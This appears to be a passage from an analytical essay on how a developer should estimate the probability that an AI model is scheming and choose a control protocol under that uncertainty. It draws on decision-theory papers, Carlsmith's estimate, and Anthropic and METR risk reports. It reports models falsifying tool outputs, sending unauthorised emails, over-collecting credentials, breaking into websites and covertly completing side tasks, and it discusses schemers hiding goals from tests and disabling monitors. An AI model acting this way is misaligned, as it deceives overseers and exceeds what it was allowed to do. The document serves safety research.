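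Suppose that 30 per cent of patients need treatment. If the designer tells the AI nothing and treats nobody, the payoff is 0 in both the best and the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang call this the distrust point. At the trust point, the attribute singles out 30 per cent of the patients. The payoff is 0.3 in the best case, where all of them need treatment, and −0.3 in the worst case, where none do. An attribute that singles out a smaller share *q* gives *q* or −*q*. On a plot of best-case against worst-case payoff, these points lie on a line of slope −1 from the distrust point to the trust point, because each patient the AI can choose adds as much to the possible gain as to the possible loss.

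The weighted payoff is (1 − α)*q* − α*q*, or *q*(1 − 2α). When α is below one half, every extra patient raises the payoff, so the designer adds patients up to the trust point. Above one half, every extra patient lowers it, so the designer doesn't use the AI. A tiny change in α around one half can switch the designer between these two choices.

The lines of equal value in this model have slope −α/(1 − α). If α is the probability of misalignment, this slope is again the odds of misalignment, with a minus sign because the worst case appears as a payoff instead of a harm. The jump comes at odds of 1 only because a wrong treatment loses exactly as much value as a right one gains. If it lost nine times as much, the jump would come at odds of 1/9, or α = 0.1.

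When between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI has more room to mislead the 2025 designer. Suppose 40 per cent need it and the attribute divides the population into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the larger group. The payoff is −0.6 in the worst case, where nobody in that group needed treatment, and still 0.4 in the best case.

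The designer can protect against this with an attribute that singles out just under 20 per cent of patients. Even if everyone in need were among the remaining 80 per cent, slightly less than half of that group would need treatment, so no permissible report could get the whole group treated. This is the hedge point, with a payoff of about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. The weighted payoffs are 0.4 − α for trust, 0.2 − 0.4α for the hedge and 0 for distrust. Trust is best up to α = 1/3, the hedge between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust above 1/2. The bend in the frontier creates the range of priors in which a compromise is best.

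Fudenberg and Liang's April 2026 revision of the model removes the hedge point by letting the designer fix in advance what fraction of each group to treat, so that the AI chooses only which patients fill the quota. The revision also renames the trust point the reliance point and writes the weight on the worst case as η. In the example with 40 per cent in need, a misaligned AI can now pick the wrong 40 per cent but can't raise the share treated to 60 per cent. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the frontier is again a straight line of slope −1. The old hedge point lies on that line, so it is never strictly better than both ends, and the designer switches directly from full reliance to full distrust at η = 1/2.

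That result holds only if the information given to the AI could be perfectly predictive. The designer can also choose information with known limits on how well it separates patients who would benefit from those who wouldn't. The 2025 paper treated such limits as an extension and found the best limits only for cases where no more than a third of patients need treatment. The revisions make these limits central and cover every case.

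The June 2026 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper includes an example in which 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With perfectly predictive information and a quota of 4/9, the payoff is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. The weighted total is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody. If the designer instead chooses information that can't identify any set of patients with a success rate below one third, and treats only one sixth of the group, everyone treated benefits in the best case, for a payoff of 1/6. In the worst case one third of them still benefit, which limits the loss to 1/18. The weighted total is then (3/8)(1/6) − (5/8)(1/18) = 1/36, so the designer gains by using the AI despite putting more weight on the worst case.

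The jump disappears as well. For this group the designer should leave the information unrestricted until η reaches about 0.28, tighten the limits gradually from there, and stop using the AI at 0.90. In the example with three age groups, 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39 would benefit, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. As η rises, the designer withdraws the AI from the oldest group at about 0.56, from the middle group at 0.71, and from the youngest at 0.90. The designer keeps the AI longest in the group whose success rate is closest to one half. In the oldest group, the designer can't set any limit that guarantees a success rate among treated patients above the group's average of 1/10.

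The difference between quotas and limits on information matters to a developer choosing among protocols. A quota reduces the possible gain and the possible loss alike, so it moves the developer along a straight frontier. Limits on information can reduce the loss from a misaligned AI more than the gain from an aligned one. In the example, they reduced the possible gain from 4/9 to 1/6 and the possible loss from 4/9 to 1/18. Controls with this asymmetry bend the frontier and create intermediate options worth choosing when the prior is neither high nor low.

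The medical setting is simpler than most AI deployments. The designer knows the success rate in each group and can count how many people receive treatment, and a wrong treatment does no more harm than a right one does good. A developer who uses an AI to write software has no known success rate to check it against, and the harm they fear may be many times the value of the task. In another respect, Fudenberg and Liang's model is more pessimistic than reality, because it assumes both that a misaligned AI does as much damage as it can and that the facts about the patients are as unfavourable as possible. They leave open what happens when the AI is partly aligned, or when its motives and the facts are not both bad at once. Their designer also decides only once and never learns from the results.

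### Delegating some decisions but not all

A developer may trust a model with one kind of work and not another. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares handing over every decision with handing over only particular kinds. In its examples, Alice considers letting an agent called Bob choose for her. Bob may know more than Alice and may want different things, and she is uncertain about both. Her uncertainty serves the same purpose as *p*, but it covers many possible sets of beliefs and values instead of two types of model.

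Herrmann and colleagues start with universal delegation, under which Alice expects to do at least as well by letting Bob choose as by choosing for herself, in every decision she could face. Their main theorem gives the condition for this. For any set of beliefs and values Bob might turn out to have, if Alice would strictly prefer one option to another on learning that he had them, Bob must strictly prefer it too. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

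The condition is so demanding because a single disagreement breaks it. Suppose that, if Bob had a certain set of beliefs and values, Alice would prefer option *a* and Bob would prefer option *b*. We can then construct a decision between two new options that amount to *a* and *b* if Bob has those beliefs and values, and are identical otherwise. If Bob has them, he will choose the option that amounts to *b*. Delegating this decision makes Alice worse off in that case and makes no difference otherwise, so she shouldn't delegate everything. The proof assumes that she might face decisions constructed this way.

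A real deployment covers a narrower range of decisions, and over a narrow range Alice can accept a lot of disagreement. Suppose she will get the chance to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. Bob will say either 60 or 40 per cent, and Alice believes he is far too timid, so that rain is certain if he says 60 and dry weather is certain if he says 40. At a price of 0.50, she expects to gain nothing if she decides herself and 0.25 if Bob decides, because he would buy only when it is going to rain. At a price of 0.90, Bob would refuse the bet even when his estimate is 60 per cent. Alice would want it if she knew his estimate, but without knowing it she would refuse too. So at every price she does at least as well by letting Bob decide, although they would often disagree.

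Bob and Alice have the same values in this case, so the conference version by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) calls it an example of "epistemic disagreement". The earlier text used it to illustrate tolerance for misalignment. The example shows that the theorem's strict condition doesn't apply to a narrow set of decisions, but it doesn't show how different Bob's values could be.

In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut. On her own she always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But half the time Bob adds 4 to the value of opening the box, and the other half he subtracts 3, so he sometimes opens a box he should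 leave shut and sometimes leaves a good one shut. Her average with Bob is about 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33 and his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If their values were close enough, she should let Bob decide.

Bob may also have access to better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater reach. In their illustration, Alice can face any of three boxes, and with sensible choices she averages about 0.67. Bob can face the same three and two better ones, and he averages 1.9. Even if he kept a fee of 1 each time, she would do better by delegating. She should delegate even if Bob is trying to make her payoff as low as possible, provided the worst he could do with his options is better than the best she could do with hers. A protocol might achieve something similar for a scheming model by restricting it to work where even a hostile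 choice does little harm. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate, since Bob may have access to much worse options than Alice has.

To apply this, Alice needs to know which decisions she and Bob are likely to face and how probable each set of beliefs and values is, but a developer rarely knows either. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and maximise expected utility, and they acknowledge that systems built on neural networks may not. The more serious gap for scheming is that the model treats each decision separately, so Bob has no reason to choose well on small matters to gain authority over large ones. A scheming AI could have that reason, which would make its good record on one kind of task weak grounds for trusting it with another.

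## Where the prior comes from

In the running example, a developer only needs to know which of four ranges contains *p*, the probability of scheming: below 0.6 per cent, between 0.6 and 7, between 7 and 33, or above 33. Before the model goes into use, they have to judge this from how they trained it, how earlier models turned out and how it behaved in tests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a numerical estimate of a closely related probability in 2023. Anthropic has since weighed the evidence about particular models in risk reports, which use words instead of numbers.

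### Carlsmith's 25 per cent

Carlsmith asks whether advanced AI systems that do well in training would do so to gain power later. He supposes that a developer trains a model that pursues goals coherently, understands that it is a model in training, and is somewhat more capable than a human. The developer uses the standard methods of 2023, first training the model to predict large amounts of text and then training it on long, varied, real-world tasks with human feedback. Given these assumptions, he estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that the model does well in training in substantial part as a strategy for getting power for itself or other AIs.

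His main argument for taking scheming seriously starts from the possibility that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. If it is, a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well. The goals that would produce equally good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore reach a schemer's goal by accident and then reinforce it because the model performs well. Alternatively, since training changes the model in many small steps, the easiest way to improve an already capable model's performance might be to give it such a goal.

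However, Carlsmith doubts that scheming would be worthwhile for a model. Performing well might not stop training from changing the model's goals. Even if the goals survived, the model might gain too little power to justify the effort. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, such as working out how its current task serves its long-term aim and watching for a chance to defect. This may lower its performance, and training selects for performance. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage a schemer gets from being able to have a very simple goal.

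The disagreement is largely about how strongly training selects among models. The number of goals that lead to scheming matters a great deal if training selects weakly among models that perform about equally well, but much less if it selects strongly against wasted reasoning.

A developer can't simply use 25 per cent as *p* for their own model, because the figure applies only to a model with the properties Carlsmith lists. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 0.4 probability that their model has those properties, and a 0.02 probability that it is scheming if it doesn't. Then *p* is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.112. If a second developer puts these probabilities at 0.1 and 0.01, their *p* is 0.034. In the running example, the first developer should choose C and the second should choose B, although both accept Carlsmith's figure.

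Carlsmith's narrower definition of scheming also excludes models that start scheming only after training or hide a goal unrelated to power, so *p* as defined here could be higher. Other differences lower *p*. He assumed that developers would have no strong tools for reading a model's internal reasoning, and he thought that fairly simple measures, such as training on shorter tasks, might reduce the risk. His estimate applies to a general kind of model, before anyone has tested a particular one.

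### What a developer can expect before testing

Anthropic's reports start with the evidence that Carlsmith's figure leaves out. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) mainly examined Claude Opus 4 as of summer 2025. They judged the risk that misaligned actions by the model would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They were only "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

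Moderate confidence that the model had no dangerous goals might mean 85 to 95 per cent, which would leave a 5 to 15 per cent probability that it had them. Although that probability isn't very low, the overall risk can be, because a model with dangerous goals would probably have lacked the ability to act on them and would have had to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a team inside Anthropic both reviewed the pilot. Both saw evidence that the published text omits. They agreed with the pilot's assessment of the level of risk, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. A reviewer can agree with the assessed level of risk while thinking *p* is higher than Anthropic does, if they also think the safeguards are better.

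In February 2026 Anthropic made three separate claims in its case about Claude Opus 4.6, which also appear in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model. The first is that any model from its current training process is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. The second is that Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The third is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but from all three it concludes that the chance of dangerous coherent goals is "very low". It rates the overall risk of sabotage separately, as "very low but not negligible".

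The first claim relies partly on experience. People had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models so widely, and in such important work, that Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs if any of these models had been pursuing hidden goals. Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability for the same conclusion to apply. Anthropic warns that this argument won't work for every future model, since it depends on the previous model not being dramatically less capable.

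A clean record also can't support a very small *p* unless the developer has other reasons for confidence. Suppose a developer has released ten models and found no schemers, and had initially thought that every rate at which its training might produce schemers, from 0 to 100 per cent, was equally plausible. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the probability that the next model is a schemer at 1/(10 + 2), or about 8 per cent. If the developer would have noticed only half of any schemers, the probability rises to about 17 per cent. The initial assumption is too pessimistic for most developers, but one who wants to claim 0.1 per cent must get most of that confidence from something other than ten clean releases.

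Anthropic concedes that a scheming model might decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for months after release. It considers this very unlikely to happen at the current level of ability without earlier failures that give warning. The argument depends on progress being gradual, so that clumsy schemers appear before careful ones.

Training is a second source of evidence. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for success at tasks. Anthropic says its tasks are generally too narrow to reward power-seeking significantly. To quantify this intuition, it gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or efforts to change the wider world. The grading failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18.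 But Opus 4.5 was the new model's immediate predecessor, so the check depends on that model's judgement and honesty.

Anthropic's researchers have also tried to make misaligned models on purpose. One model misbehaved in some settings but not others, with no single goal behind its behavior. Models they trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted lying when pressed. Another model, trained to have a hidden objective, readily confessed it until they trained the model intensively again. These results are some evidence that small departures from ordinary training don't easily produce a consistent schemer. But most of the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might be easier to turn into a schemer.

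### How much a clean assessment counts

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and found about as little misaligned behaviour as in the best recent models, and no sign that it was deliberately underperforming or tampering with its safety tests in ways that would affect Anthropic's decisions. However, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at quietly finishing a suspicious side task during ordinary work when told to do so. In a separate test that it had not designed to measure alignment, Anthropic also found mildly concerning behaviour that it would not have expected from the main assessment.

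How far a clean result should lower *p* depends on Anthropic's third claim, that the model couldn't have hidden its goals. Suppose a developer starts at 10 per cent and a benign model always passes the test. If a schemer would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers *p* only to 9.1 per cent. If a schemer would pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it to about 0.55 per cent. In the running example, a developer in the first case should stay with protocol C, while one in the second could use A, the lightest of the three, even though both saw the same test result.

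Anthropic bases the third claim on the model's unreliability at complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work or conceal its reasoning, and some exploratory study of its internals. The model's skill at side tasks counts against this claim, because a model that can work unnoticed when told to might also do so for its own ends. Anthropic found this result concerning but judged the skill too limited so far to undermine its other conclusions much. As models improve, a developer can get equally clean results but have less reason to rely on them.

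Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, changed the rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models". The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the step in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was equivalent to several ordinary releases. A step that large further weakens the argument from experience, which assumes that a new model will resemble the last one.

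The update again begins with experience from earlier models and possible sources of misalignment. It then discusses how Anthropic monitored training, followed by the abilities a model would need to hide its goals, such as reasoning opaquely, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised several passages. One revision clarified that the simulated attacks on the training monitor had covered a key component, not the full system. Another limited some statements about risk to the kinds of failure Anthropic had already identified in Mythos Preview, rather than every future alignment risk. Both changes narrow the evidence a developer can draw from the update.

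### The claims of August 2026

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's specific claims still supported "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The new rating therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had found more reason to suspect its models of scheming.

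The August report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, divides risk into factors much like those used here. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic's statement that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" concerns only the first factor. "Pervasive" means that it appears across a broad range of situations. Anthropic supports the statement with four lines of evidence and rates what each implies.

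| Evidence | Unknown pervasive misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training processes used | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | unlikely |
| All four together | very unlikely |

Whether four such judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 10 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 30 per cent, and that the developer would have given even odds without this evidence. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the developer can multiply their odds: 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441, or about 0.2 per cent. If they all rest on the same facts, the developer has no reason to go below 10 per cent.

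They do overlap. thezvi points out that Anthropic itself admits many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities, meaning that they could get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they have such abilities, and that *p* is 10 per cent if they do and 0.2 per cent if they don't. The total is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 1.2 per cent, and more than four fifths of it comes from the case in which Anthropic is wrong about covert abilities. Better evidence about those abilities could therefore lower the total severalfold, while more evidence of the other kinds would hardly lower it.

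Pervasive misalignment is also not quite the same as scheming. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in particular situations as a separate category, "context-dependent", and claims, with less confidence, that the expected harm from it is low. thezvi objects that the situation might be one in which the model is confident nobody is testing it. A model that misbehaves only then may be scheming in the full sense, so a developer estimating *p* has to add some of the probability of context-dependent misalignment to the probability of pervasive misalignment. The developer can't determine how much to add from Anthropic's claim about expected harm.

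Although he criticises parts of the evidence, thezvi accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, assuming Model 2 resembles earlier Claude models. He is less persuaded that Anthropic would have noticed it. Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during evaluations, and Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. If monitoring missed openly visible intrusions, finding no sign of covert ones is weaker evidence against misalignment.

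*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR's reviewers of the pilot had seen further evidence. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can find faults in the reasoning, but they are less able to check the facts that Anthropic's estimate of *p* depends on.

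### From a verbal rating to a range

An overall rating of "low" or "very low" roughly measures *p* × *h*, plus any risk from models that aren't scheming. In February, Anthropic's definition of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but by August, according to thezvi, it excluded honest mistakes. The two ratings therefore cover different risks, and the increase between them may understate how much Anthropic's view of deliberate harm changed.

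Other risks may account for part of the rating, so it gives only an upper limit on *p*, equal to the overall risk divided by *h*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that "very low" means a risk of at most 0.1 per cent and "low" means at most 1 per cent. The limits on *p* are then as follows.

| Harm probability (*h*) | "Very low" (0.1%) | "Low" (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
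| 0.05 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 10% | no limit |

If *h* is 0.5, "very low" keeps *p* within the range where the developer in the running example should choose A, but if *h* is 0.01, *p* could be anywhere up to 10 per cent, and the best choice could be A, B or C. A reader who thinks "very low" means 1 per cent has to multiply every figure in the "very low" column by ten.

Even the verbal risk labels are easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text said "very low". With the numbers used here, that error raised the upper limit on *p* tenfold.

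The *h* in this calculation has to be the one the rating is based on, which is the chance that a scheming model would cause catastrophic harm under Anthropic's own safeguards. The February report gave priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. A small company may worry about losing its customer data, which a schemer could cause far more easily. If the company divides 0.1 per cent by its own *h* of 0.3, it concludes that *p* is at most 0.33 per cent, but if Anthropic's *h* was 0.01, the rating is consistent with a *p* of up to 10 per cent.

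A developer can check the August rating against its factors. Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means 60 per cent, the safeguards would fail to prevent 40 per cent of the harm. If every model with this misalignment would also cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards stopped it, *p* must be below 2.5 per cent to keep this part of the risk below 1 per cent, and below 0.25 per cent to keep it below 0.1 per cent. If *p* is higher, Anthropic must be assuming that many such models would never cause a catastrophe, even without safeguards.

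thezvi rejects the claim about mitigation, on the ground that a developer who has failed to detect pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have mitigated it. Someone who agrees might put the unprevented share at 80 per cent. Holding the rating fixed and dividing by the larger share would halve the limit on *p*, as though weak safeguards were a reason to trust the model. What should change is the rating. The evidence about the model's goals is the same as before, so *p* stays where it was and the overall risk doubles.

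Expert surveys are also difficult to turn into a prior probability of scheming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's responses. The experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks. The probability of harm depends partly on how people use AI systems and how well safeguards work, so a developer would have to separate out those factors before drawing any conclusion about whether a particular model is scheming.

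### Everyday misbehaviour

Developers often catch current models misbehaving in smaller ways. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the model sometimes falsified the output of tools that had failed. In rare cases it sent unauthorized emails to complete a task, and in internal use it collected login credentials too aggressively. Anthropic attributes this behavior mostly to a simple goal of finishing the assigned work. It knew of no case in which the model seemed to have tried to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning.

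A model that falsifies a result to look successful is deceptive but not necessarily scheming. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from models that care only about their score on the current task. A model that cares only about its score has a reason to overstate its results but no reason to wait months for an opportunity. It could still do serious harm if that were the easiest way to get a high score. It could also meet the wider definition of scheming used here if it planned an elaborate deception over a long task.

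Misbehaviour of this kind raises *p* only if it is more common among schemers than among benign models. Suppose that *p* is 5 per cent, and that 80 per cent of benign models and 90 per cent of schemers would sometimes overstate their results. Catching the model overstating its results then raises *p* to 5.6 per cent. But a careful schemer might avoid small lies to keep the developer's trust. If only 60 per cent of schemers would overstate their results, the same discovery lowers *p* to 3.8 per cent. In both cases the developer learns little about scheming, because most benign models have the same fault.

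Evidence of covert planning would change *p* far more. Suppose a test would catch 20 per cent of schemers, but only 1 per cent of benign models, disabling a monitor and concealing it. One such finding would raise *p* from 5 to about 51 per cent.

Overstated results can also be a sign of a problem with the training process, and this may matter more than what they show directly. If graders reward work that only looks correct, the model may learn to deceive them, and may then deceive in other situations too. Anthropic describes this as the main way it could foresee dangerous coherent goals arising in the near future. But in its own experiments, a model that learned to cheat in training misbehaved more widely without developing a consistent goal.

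Suppose a developer believes that sound training gives a 1 per cent chance of scheming and flawed training a 10 per cent chance. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that their training is flawed, *p* is 2.8 per cent. If the model overstates its results so often that they raise that 20 per cent to 60 per cent, *p* rises to 6.4 per cent, just below the point where the choice switches from B to C. The same suspicion applies to the next model they train in the same way, even if they teach it to stop overstating its results.

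## Choosing when the prior is uncertain

The main objection to choosing a protocol by expected value is that nobody can defend a single value of *p*. Two careful readers of the same risk report could estimate *p* at 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a climate forecast to illustrate the general problem. Someone who puts the probability of more than four degrees of warming by 2080 at 0.75 would struggle to explain why it shouldn't be 0.75001.

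One response is to represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the developer in the running example, with *L* still at 100, can say only that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.1. The no-work formula then gives each protocol a range of expected values. The table shows each protocol's expected value at *p* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.1, along with its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best protocol for that value of *p*.

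| Protocol | Value at *p* = 0.001 | Value at *p* = 0.1 | Regret at *p* = 0.001 | Regret at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.919 | −2.145 | 0 | 2.495 |
| B | 0.794 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| C | 0.499 | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.350 |

A developer who can say how plausible the different values of *p* are can keep the same rule and use the average *p* for a single decision, because expected value is linear in *p*. If 0.001 and 0.1 are equally plausible, the average is 0.0505 and B is best, at 0.507 against 0.424 for C. The average is much closer to the higher estimate than people may expect. If one adviser says 0.001 and another says 0.2, the average is about 0.1, and C is best. A developer who used the geometric mean instead would get 0.014 and choose B.

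### Rules for a range of priors

A developer who won't weigh the values against each other can still rule out some protocols. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines *maximality* as preferring one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. C is better than D at every *p* from 0.001 to 0.1, so the developer can rule out D, which leaves the model off. They can't rule out A, B or C, because each is the best protocol somewhere in the range. The three aren't tied, because raising B's usefulness from 0.80 to 0.81 would break a tie but leaves all three permissible.

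*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares maximality with several other rules, including E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best for at least one probability in the set. The two rules give different results for protocol E from the earlier discussion of mixtures, which has a usefulness of 0.83 and a harm probability of 0.15. Maximality permits E because no single rival beats it across the whole range, but E-admissibility excludes it because, for each value of *p*, at least one rival beats it. Neither rule helps the developer choose between A, B and C.

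To get a single answer, the developer can choose the protocol whose lowest expected value over the range of *p* is highest, a rule that Troffaes lists as Γ-maximin. Every protocol that does useful work loses value as *p* rises, so its lowest value is at the top of the range. At *p* = 0.1, A is worth −2.145, B 0.22, C 0.35 and D 0. Under this rule, the developer chooses C, which has an expected value of at least 0.35 if the range contains the true *p*.

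Many people choose as the worst-value rule recommends when they don't know the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single probability of drawing blue justifies both choices, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The worst-value rule justifies both. Red has a guaranteed chance of 1/3 while blue might have none, and "not red" has a guaranteed chance of 2/3 while "not blue" might have only 1/3.

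The encyclopedia also cites a different explanation of the preference by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, which is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them. A developer has more reason for this suspicion than someone betting on an urn, because a scheming model may have influenced the evidence about itself.

The worst-value rule gives the same choice as a single prior of 0.1, so the developer still has to defend a number, in this case 0.1 as the upper limit. If they lower the limit to 0.05, B's worst value is 0.51 and C's is 0.425, and the rule selects B. If they raise the limit above one third, the rule selects D.

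Setting the limit at *p* = 1 gives the full worst case. A's expected value is then −30, B's −5, C's −1 and D's 0, so the developer leaves the model off. Even a protocol with a harm probability of one in a billion would have a lower expected value than D. A developer who is ever going to use a model therefore can't rely on the full worst case alone.

Minimising the largest regret takes both ends of the range into account. The gap between any two protocols is linear in *p*, so each protocol's largest regret is at one end of the range. It is 2.495 for A, 0.13 for B, 0.421 for C and 0.919 for D, so the rule selects B. By choosing B over C, the developer accepts a guaranteed 0.22 instead of 0.35, but falls only 0.125 short of the best choice if *p* is 0.001, compared with 0.421 for C.

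Regret depends on which options are available, which can lead to the strange result that withdrawing an option the developer would never have picked changes their choice between the other two. Suppose the range runs from 0.001 to 0.15. B's largest regret is then 0.345 and C's is still 0.421, so the developer chooses B. If A is withdrawn, B becomes the best protocol at *p* = 0.001 and C's largest regret falls to 0.296, so the developer switches to C.

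Some philosophers reject ranges altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities, using a variant of an argument about bets offered one after another. For example, suppose that a developer's *p* ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The first bet pays 3 if the model is scheming and loses 2 if it isn't, and the second pays 3 if it isn't scheming and loses 2 if it is. Each has a worst expected value of 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, so a developer who judges them separately by the worst-value rule refuses both, although together they pay 1 whether or not the model is scheming. The problem matters less for deployments of the same model, which seldom offset each other because scheming would endanger all of them.

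### A guess with a cap

Using a range of priors gives a developer's best guess no more weight than the values at either end. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a way to use a guess without relying on it completely. They exclude any procedure whose worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case risk by more than a chosen amount, then pick from the rest the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from experience.

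In the running example, D has the lowest worst-case loss, which is zero. If the model is scheming, the expected loss under any protocol is 100*h*, so a limit of 5 units of loss caps *h* at 0.05, and a limit of 1 unit caps it at 0.01. We take *p* = 0.01 as the guess.

| Protocol | Value at *p* = 0.01 | Cap of 0.05 on *h* | Cap of 0.01 on *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9405 − 0.30 = 0.641 | excluded | excluded |
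| B | 0.792 − 0.05 = 0.742 | allowed, best | excluded |
| C | 0.495 − 0.01 = 0.485 | allowed | allowed, best |
| D | 0 | allowed | allowed |

The cap of 0.05 doesn't change the choice at *p* = 0.01, where B is already the best protocol. It protects a developer whose guess is too low. With a guess of 0.001 and no cap, the developer would choose A, and would be 2.495 worse off than under C if *p* were really 0.1. With the cap they choose B, which lowers expected value by 0.125 if the guess is right but limits the shortfall to 0.13 if *p* is really 0.1. The cap of 0.01 lowers expected value much more, by 0.257 at *p* = 0.01, because it forces the choice of C.

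The developer could instead apply the limit to the range of priors. C has the highest guaranteed value over that range, 0.35. If the developer accepts a guaranteed value up to 0.15 lower, B also qualifies, and B is better than C at *p* = 0.01. This lets the developer distrust the guess somewhat without planning as if scheming were certain.

### Hurwicz's weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes it as choosing the option with the highest weighted average of its best-case and worst-case utility. If the best case is a benign model and the worst case is a schemer, and the developer gives the worst case a weight of *k*, a protocol's score is

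(1 − *k*)*u* − *kLh*.

This is the no-work formula with *k* in place of *p*, so a developer with *k* = 0.1 chooses C, as they would with *p* = 0.1.

The prior *p* is a belief about a particular model, and evidence about that model should change it. The textbook chapter *Decision theory* describes Hurwicz's weight *k* as a measure of optimism and pessimism, which makes it a fact about the person choosing. A developer with a fixed *k* would use the same protocol for a model with years of reassuring evidence and for one caught disabling a monitor, if the scores were the same. The developer might be more or less cautious than they would like, but they couldn't be wrong about *k* in the way they could be wrong about *p*.

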